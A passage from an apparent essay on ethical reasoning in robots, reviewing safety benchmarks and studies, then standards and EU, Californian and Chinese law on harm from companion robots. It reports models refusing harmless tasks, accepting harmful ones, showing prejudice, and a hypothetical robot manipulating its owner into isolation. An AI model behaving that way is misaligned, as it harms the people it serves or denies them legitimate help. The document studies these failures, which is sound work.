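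The model also made mistakes of common sense. In a live demonstration over video, it correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion, it refused to allow cutting a banana because it misapplied a rule about fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers point out that some people would agree about the egg, so this was partly a moral disagreement. They conclude that a constitution has to work together with common sense.

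Written rules have the practical advantage that the people who live or work with a robot can read and change them. A factory might want its robots to stop moving whenever someone comes near, but a hospital robot may have to keep working beside people. The researchers suggest that humans review any generated constitution before a robot uses it.

### Knowing when to step in

ASIMOV tests how a model evaluates an instruction, but preventing harm also depends on timing. The second version of the benchmark, by Jindal and colleagues, includes 287 short artificial videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. The model has to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human judges by an average of 0.75 seconds, and were within half a second in 56% of videos.

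Half a second matters when a cup slides off a table, because the cup hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. It matters less when a child is walking towards a swimming pool. The model also answered after seeing the video, so it did not have to recognise the danger as the danger developed or move a robot's arm in time.

Models also had trouble respecting the limits of a particular robot body. Between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke a stated limit, depending on the model. Models that the researchers trained on examples that spelled out the reasoning did better than all the leading general-purpose models. So a model can learn to apply a safety rule more reliably by practising the reasoning, though the tests of this involved pointing at objects in pictures.

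The second version covers only physical injury. Its questions about the child with a pill in his mouth do not cover how frightened he might be if a robot seized him. That makes it a narrower test for a companion robot than the original, which had broader labels, so an upsetting instruction could at least be classed as undesirable.

### Pity, disgust and a missing wheelchair

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) studied harms that have more to do with how a robot treats people. They gave two older language models short prompts about a robot meeting someone, and changed only the description of the person. One task was to choose the robot's facial expression. GPT-3.5 mostly chose happiness or a neutral face, but chose pity for blind people and people who cannot speak, and sadness for paralysed people and amputees.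 Mistral 7B chose disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people, and fear for Arabs.

A robot that looked at its disabled owner with pity every morning could do emotional harm. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which disabled people describe such pity as demeaning. In other tasks, GPT-3.5 rated blind and paralysed people as less trustworthy to work with. When it had to choose someone to cook dinner, it almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability.

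No physical robot took part, and these models are now very old. But the experiment shows the risk of relying on a model's judgment for something that a simple rule could settle. Giving the robot the same friendly expression for everyone it meets would prevent the harm completely, but the robot would also look friendly when that is inappropriate, such as at a funeral.

Azeem and colleagues also tested four chatbots from December 2023 with 31 harmful tasks. HuggingChat, which ran a model from Meta, rated 10 of them acceptable. ChatGPT accepted 8, Gemini accepted 3 and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid without permission, which would leave a wheelchair user stranded. The models were more likely to reject a task that named a crime than one that described it. All of them rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction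 to photograph a shower room every fifteen minutes.

The models failed to detect that the situation was morally charged, and how to detect this is the first of Scheutz's nine open questions. They had a norm against the act but did not connect it to the description.

The chatbots had to rate how difficult each task was for a robot, and in one of the test's two versions they also had to say whether the task was acceptable. Errors fell from about a fifth of tasks to about an eighth when that question was included. A supporter of Scheutz could say that the same model made fewer dangerous mistakes when it had to consider ethics explicitly.

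But Azeem and colleagues counted it as an error when a model called a harmful task feasible. A model asked only how difficult it would be to poison someone answers correctly if it says the task is feasible. The error rate may have been lower in the second version partly because that version gave the models a proper place to object. The experimenters also ran each condition only once and did not try to quantify the differences precisely.

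They set a much stricter standard than ASIMOV's percentages and consider a model unsafe for general use in a robot if it accepts even one harmful task, just as engineers would ground a new aircraft after one critical failure. All four models failed this standard. It is right for tasks such as poisoning, where a single mistake could be fatal. A percentage is more informative for comparing models, or for questions on which people disagree, like the egg.

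### The newest models

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 and another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The company's robots use a reasoning model to work through a task and an action model to control movement. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* explains that the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses an unsafe command from the action model. It also tests whether the reasoning model recognises impossible tasks or asks a person for help.

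ASIMOV-Agentic comes closer to testing what a care robot needs than a list of questions about pictures does, because a robot that is unsure whether its owner has fallen or is exercising should be able to ask. However, the benchmark tests only the model's decisions, and a company that builds both the model and the test has an interest in the result. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient. The benchmark does not certify a complete robot or determine what a particular robot may do in a particular place.

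The new reasoning model also stops when a person is close and resumes when the area is empty, according to The Next Web. This is a traditional safeguard, except that a learned model has to notice the person. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop this way is part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping can also cause an accident, as it did in Scheutz's warehouse example.

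In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the next version in November and presented it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. According to a Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, Google trained it to recognise people, babies and pets, as well as fire and chemical risks. Parada told reporters that the robot can identify hazards while it works and change its path to avoid them. If so, this addresses the hardest part of the vacuum robot's problem with the cat.

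The same report describes earlier tests in which a group called Robocurve gave robots dangerous instructions. One robot had a baguette and a baby doll in front of it and was told to stab the object that was not the bread. Across the tests, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk 27% of the time. These tests don't show how the newer Gemini model would behave, but they are more relevant than a chatbot's opinion of a task because they involve robots that act.

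*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised work. It recommends combining several levels of safety, from reflexes that avoid collisions to reasoning about what will happen much later. The practical question is how much this reasoning adds to the simpler safeguards.

### A fair comparison

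An experiment could answer that question by comparing two robots with the same body, sensors and safeguards, only one of which also reasons about harm and norms. Other people would invent the test situations after the designers had finished both robots, so that the designers could not tailor either one to the test. The experimenters would then count the harms, including those caused by unnecessary interventions.

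They would also have to record which part of the robot prevented each harm. If a robot decides to push past a child and its bumper stops it, the bumper has protected the child from a failure in the robot's reasoning. *From bits to atoms* proposes a scheme that would help. It grades the physical consequences, from a task that goes wrong without unsafe movement up to severe injury or death, and separately records whether the independent safety mechanisms were working.

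Such an experiment would have to be large if good safeguards already prevent most injuries. Suppose the safeguarded robot hurts someone in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and reasoning halves that rate. The experimenters would need to test each robot in about 47,000 situations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They could run most of these tests in simulation, or concentrate on situations in which safeguards are likely to fail. Concentrating on those situations would require fewer tests, but it would exaggerate how much reasoning helps in an ordinary home.

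Simulation is much less useful for measuring emotional harm than physical harm, such as falling into a hole. A simulated patient cannot feel humiliated by a reminder or slowly lose touch with her friends. To measure these harms, researchers would have to have people live with both kinds of robot for months and ask them how they felt.

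## What standards and laws require of robot makers

Several laws and standards already require or advise robot makers to prevent harm, and some explicitly include psychological harm. These rules apply to the people who make and sell robots, who can satisfy nearly all of them with good safeguards. Most require only what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent, though a few would be hard to follow with a machine that cannot judge a person's situation.

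### Voluntary standards

A standard binds a maker only if a law or contract requires compliance. The one closest to Scheutz's concerns is BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental wellbeing, and its list of hazards includes deception and addiction to robots. Under the guide, designers should identify these hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, as they would for physical hazards such as sharp edges. The designers do the ethical reasoning, so a robot that does none, such as a doll that stops crying after a minute, could still comply.

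ISO 13482, an international safety standard from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or help people walk. Its committee has since drafted a revision for service robots more generally. The 2014 standard is mostly about physical injury, but it also lists mental stress and wrong decisions by the robot as hazards. It doesn't necessarily require the robot to have good judgment, because a maker can also reduce the risk of wrong decisions by letting the robot make fewer decisions.

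IEEE 7014, published in 2024, covers emulated empathy, meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate people's emotions, such as a robot that looks sad when its owner leaves the room. Like BS 8611, it guides the people who design and run such systems and does not require the machine itself to have ethical principles.

### Stress and the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Makers will have to reduce the psychological stress on a machine's operator to the minimum possible. Where relevant, a machine with some autonomy must also respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or facial expressions, and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

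A care robot could meet most of this requirement with a script, such as "I am going to lift you now because it is time for breakfast". Responding "appropriately" is harder, since the same sentence would be a poor response to someone who had just started crying. This requirement comes closer than any other in the regulation to what Malle and Scheutz call moral communication.

Other provisions favour safeguards. Makers must first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend much the same approach. An autonomous machine's control system must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A robot that carries trays could therefore help someone who has fainted only if its maker had included emergencies in its task. An explicit ethical agent can comply by reasoning within its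 task, but it may not take on new tasks even when its principles seem to require them.

The regulation also requires that a lost network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. This is relevant to Scheutz's elder-care robot, which cannot reach its supervisor while its patient is in pain. However, the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a maker could argue that a few hours of untreated pain do not qualify.

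The protection against stress has gaps. The general rule covers operators, including people who operate, clean, repair or move the machine. A woman who gives her companion robot instructions is probably an operator, but her visiting grandson may not be. A second rule on psychological stress covers people who share a space with a machine, but it is in a section on moving parts, so it fits the fear of being hit by a robot's arm much better than the loneliness of someone who has stopped seeing her friends.

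The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use and information technology equipment if certain other electrical or radio rules cover them. It covers a hospital's linen robot but probably not a home vacuum robot, and lawyers could argue either way about a companion robot. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, partly fills this gap for consumer products. Its preamble mentions risks to mental health from connected products, especially for children.

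The rules for machines that use AI are still changing. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them, so makers do not yet know exactly what they will have to do.

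### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, whether or not the system has a body. One ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. It applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability.

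The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that under the Commission's guidelines, psychological harm can count as significant harm, depending on its severity and context. A recital in the preamble to the EU AI Act adds that harm may accumulate over time. This matters for companion robots because each conversation may do very little damage. The guidelines are not binding, and according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, authorities have to assess each case individually.

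Suppose a robot claims to be lonely whenever its owner wants to go out, and she gives up her friends as a result. If the maker programmed the robot to do this, the ban very likely applies. If the robot learned in training that sad remarks prolong conversations, the effect may be the same, but it is less clear that anyone used a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The ban probably does not cover a robot that falsely praises its owner's piano playing, because this is unlikely to cause significant harm.

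A robot can comply without any moral reasoning if its maker never builds or trains manipulation into it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for a breach at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine goes to the state and does not help the woman who lost her friends.

### Companion chatbots, robots and toys

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers AI systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not human. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every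 three hours to take a break.

The law does not exempt chatbots with bodies. It excludes simple voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A robot like Moxie could therefore fall under it. Paro, the robotic seal, does not converse, so the law could not cover it. The law regulates some of the most serious emotional harm without requiring an explicit ethical agent, because a timer can deliver the reminders it requires and a program that recognises talk of suicide can give a fixed response.

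China's rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. In a December 2025 draft, the country's internet regulator proposed requiring providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, a description that fits a talking companion robot as well as an app.

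Assessing dependence is much harder than counting hours of use, since the same amount of conversation may help a housebound user but draw another away from friends. A provider could still use a crude threshold or have staff review individual cases. But a robot that has to tell these users apart by itself and choose a suitable response needs something close to explicit ethical reasoning. Requiring providers to assess dependence also reduces users' privacy, since providers have to monitor their feelings.

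The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will also require makers to consider risks to children's mental health, including those from digital toys. It covers physical AI toys, and makers can comply by using safeguards such as limits on conversation.

| Rule | Date | Psychological harm | Physical robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BS 8611 | 2016, revised 2023; voluntary | Included | Included |
| ISO 13482 | 2014; voluntary | Mental stress | Personal care robots |
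| IEEE 7014 | 2024; voluntary | Effects of emulated empathy | Those that emulate empathy |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Stress | Most, but not many household devices |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 | If significant | Those with AI |
| California's SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Mainly suicide and self-harm | Those that converse and sustain a relationship |
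| China's rules | Since 15 July 2026 | Extreme emotions and dependence, in the draft | Probably those that simulate a personality |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | From 1 August 2030 | Children's mental health | Toys |

### A user who becomes depressed

These rules are meant to prevent harm. The main European law on compensation after someone has been hurt will be the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products, including software, first supplied or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

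Suppose a woman buys a new companion robot in March 2027. The robot learns that she talks longer if it sounds disappointed when she says goodnight. She gradually stops seeing her friends. In May 2028 a doctor diagnoses her with clinical depression and prescribes therapy, and she sues the robot's maker.

A claimant under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) first has to show that she has suffered damage the directive covers. It counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as a form of personal injury. Under the recitals, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the person's general state of health and be of a kind that could require therapy or treatment. Courts should take account of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases.

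Her depression qualifies, but her loneliness in the months before would not have qualified on its own. A toddler's tears, the humiliation of constant reminders and an undiscovered lie also fall below the threshold, as does ordinary grief when a company switches off a robot. The classification includes prolonged grief disorder but defines it as a response to the death of a person. A child who became clinically depressed after losing a robot like Moxie could meet the threshold, but she would still have to show that the robot was defective.

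A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court would consider what the public at large may expect and what the intended users need. If the maker advertised the robot to people who live alone, it should have expected some of them to become dependent on it. A warning in the manual would not excuse an otherwise defective robot. The maker also could not avoid liability by arguing that the robot taught itself to sound disappointed, because a recital states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

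The maker might argue that the robot only talked, and that the directive does not treat information as a product. That exclusion concerns the content of files such as e-books, but her complaint is about how the software behaved towards her over fourteen months. The argument therefore looks weak, though no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part. Suppose that 8 in 100 people like her become depressed within this period without a robot, and 12 in 100 do with one. If the robot never prevents depression, it accounts for 4 of the 12 cases, so the chance that it caused hers is about 33%. If 20 in 100 became depressed with the robot, the chance would be 12/20, or 60%.

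The directive makes causation easier to prove in two ways. If the robot is defective and her depression is typical of that kind of defect, the court must presume the causal link. If proof is excessively difficult, for instance because she would have to explain how an AI system works, she needs to show only that the defect is a likely cause. On the first set of numbers, she would probably still lose without further evidence, and nobody has done the long-term studies that would supply real numbers. The robot's records might help. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker does not comply, the court must presume a defect.

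The maker could still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. It might cite the lack of long-term studies. The buyer could answer that BS 8611 listed addiction to robots as a hazard in 2016, more than ten years before she bought the robot. The listing shows that people knew of the general danger, but not that they knew this robot's way of saying goodnight was dangerous. Some member states may also choose not to allow this defence.

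If she wins, she can recover the cost of her therapy and any lost income. Compensation for her suffering depends on national law. Companies that sell companion robots sometimes go bankrupt. If the maker has, she may get nothing unless another company is liable or her country has a compensation scheme.

A robot first supplied before 9 December 2026 remains under the 1985 directive, which covers personal injury but does not mention psychological health. However, the new directive's recitals treat a substantial software update as a new supply of the product. A 2027 update that turned an old household robot into a companion might therefore bring it under the new rules.

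### Defects and bad decisions

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argued in 2018 that product liability suits implicit ethical agents but not explicit ones. A smart toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, however intelligent it is. An explicit agent's failure does not prove a defect in the same way, because its maker relies on it to make decisions and can guarantee only that it will always take certain things into account, not that each result will be good. They concluded that the law would need something closer to "a standard of due care", applied to the machine's own behaviour. This resembles negligence, in which a court asks whether someone acted as carefully as a reasonable person would have.

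One can test this claim with two versions of the companion robot. The first has a safeguard that ends conversations after half an hour, but a fault in its clock lets them run all evening. The second has no limit and judges each evening whether talking is good for its owner. She rarely rings anyone, so it wrongly concludes that she has no friends to ring. On Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' view, the first robot is defective, while the second has made a bad decision.

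The new directive does not distinguish between the two. The court has to decide whether the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and the maker may have to pay even if its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' claim that product liability is inadequate for explicit agents is therefore too strong for the EU, at least as the law is written.

They had also worried that strict liability would give makers little reason to be open about their technology. The disclosure rules address this, since a maker who hides evidence is worse off. They also suggested that whoever supplied the ethical reasoning component might be to blame for a bad decision. Under the directive, the supplier of a defective component can be liable alongside the robot's maker, so the woman does not have to work out which of them to sue first.

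But part of their argument still holds. People are not entitled to expect perfect judgment from a robot any more than from a carer. To decide whether the second robot was defective, the court would probably have to consider what it could have known, whether it should have asked her about her friends, and whether a sensible companion might have made the same mistake. These are questions about due care, but unlike in ordinary negligence, they concern the robot's decision, and the maker is liable for a defect however careful it was itself. The same questions would arise if a robot misjudged why Fossa's patient was refusing food.

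Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, disagrees about how urgent the problem is. He classifies most current AI systems, including self-driving cars, as implicit agents because their moral behaviour consists of built-in safety constraints. If he is right, most claims will resemble the one about the faulty clock. His classification is less convincing for a robot that uses a language model to decide what to say to a lonely person, since nobody has written a constraint for each reply.

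Czyszczoń thinks Moor's categories are still useful but do not show who should be responsible when a system adapts to its users. He proposes also classifying systems by complexity, autonomy and predictability, and attaching duties to each factor. For example, a more autonomous system would need more human oversight, and a less predictable one would need better records. This could help a regulator before a robot goes on sale, but it would help the depressed woman less, because he has not set thresholds for the three factors and the directive makes the manufacturer liable for defects whether or not the robot is predictable.

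He also discusses a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier, and notes that the Commission marked it for possible withdrawal in February 2025. Without it, people whose claims fall outside product liability depend on national law, such as someone whose robot caused her months of distress but no medically recognised damage.

Under the directive, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. A robot sold to detect falls could therefore be defective because it missed one, while the same robot sold only for conversation might not be. The law supports a duty not to neglect an assigned task more clearly than a duty to rescue. It also gives a cautious company a reason to advertise its robot as a companion and not mention safety, even if the robot can call for help.
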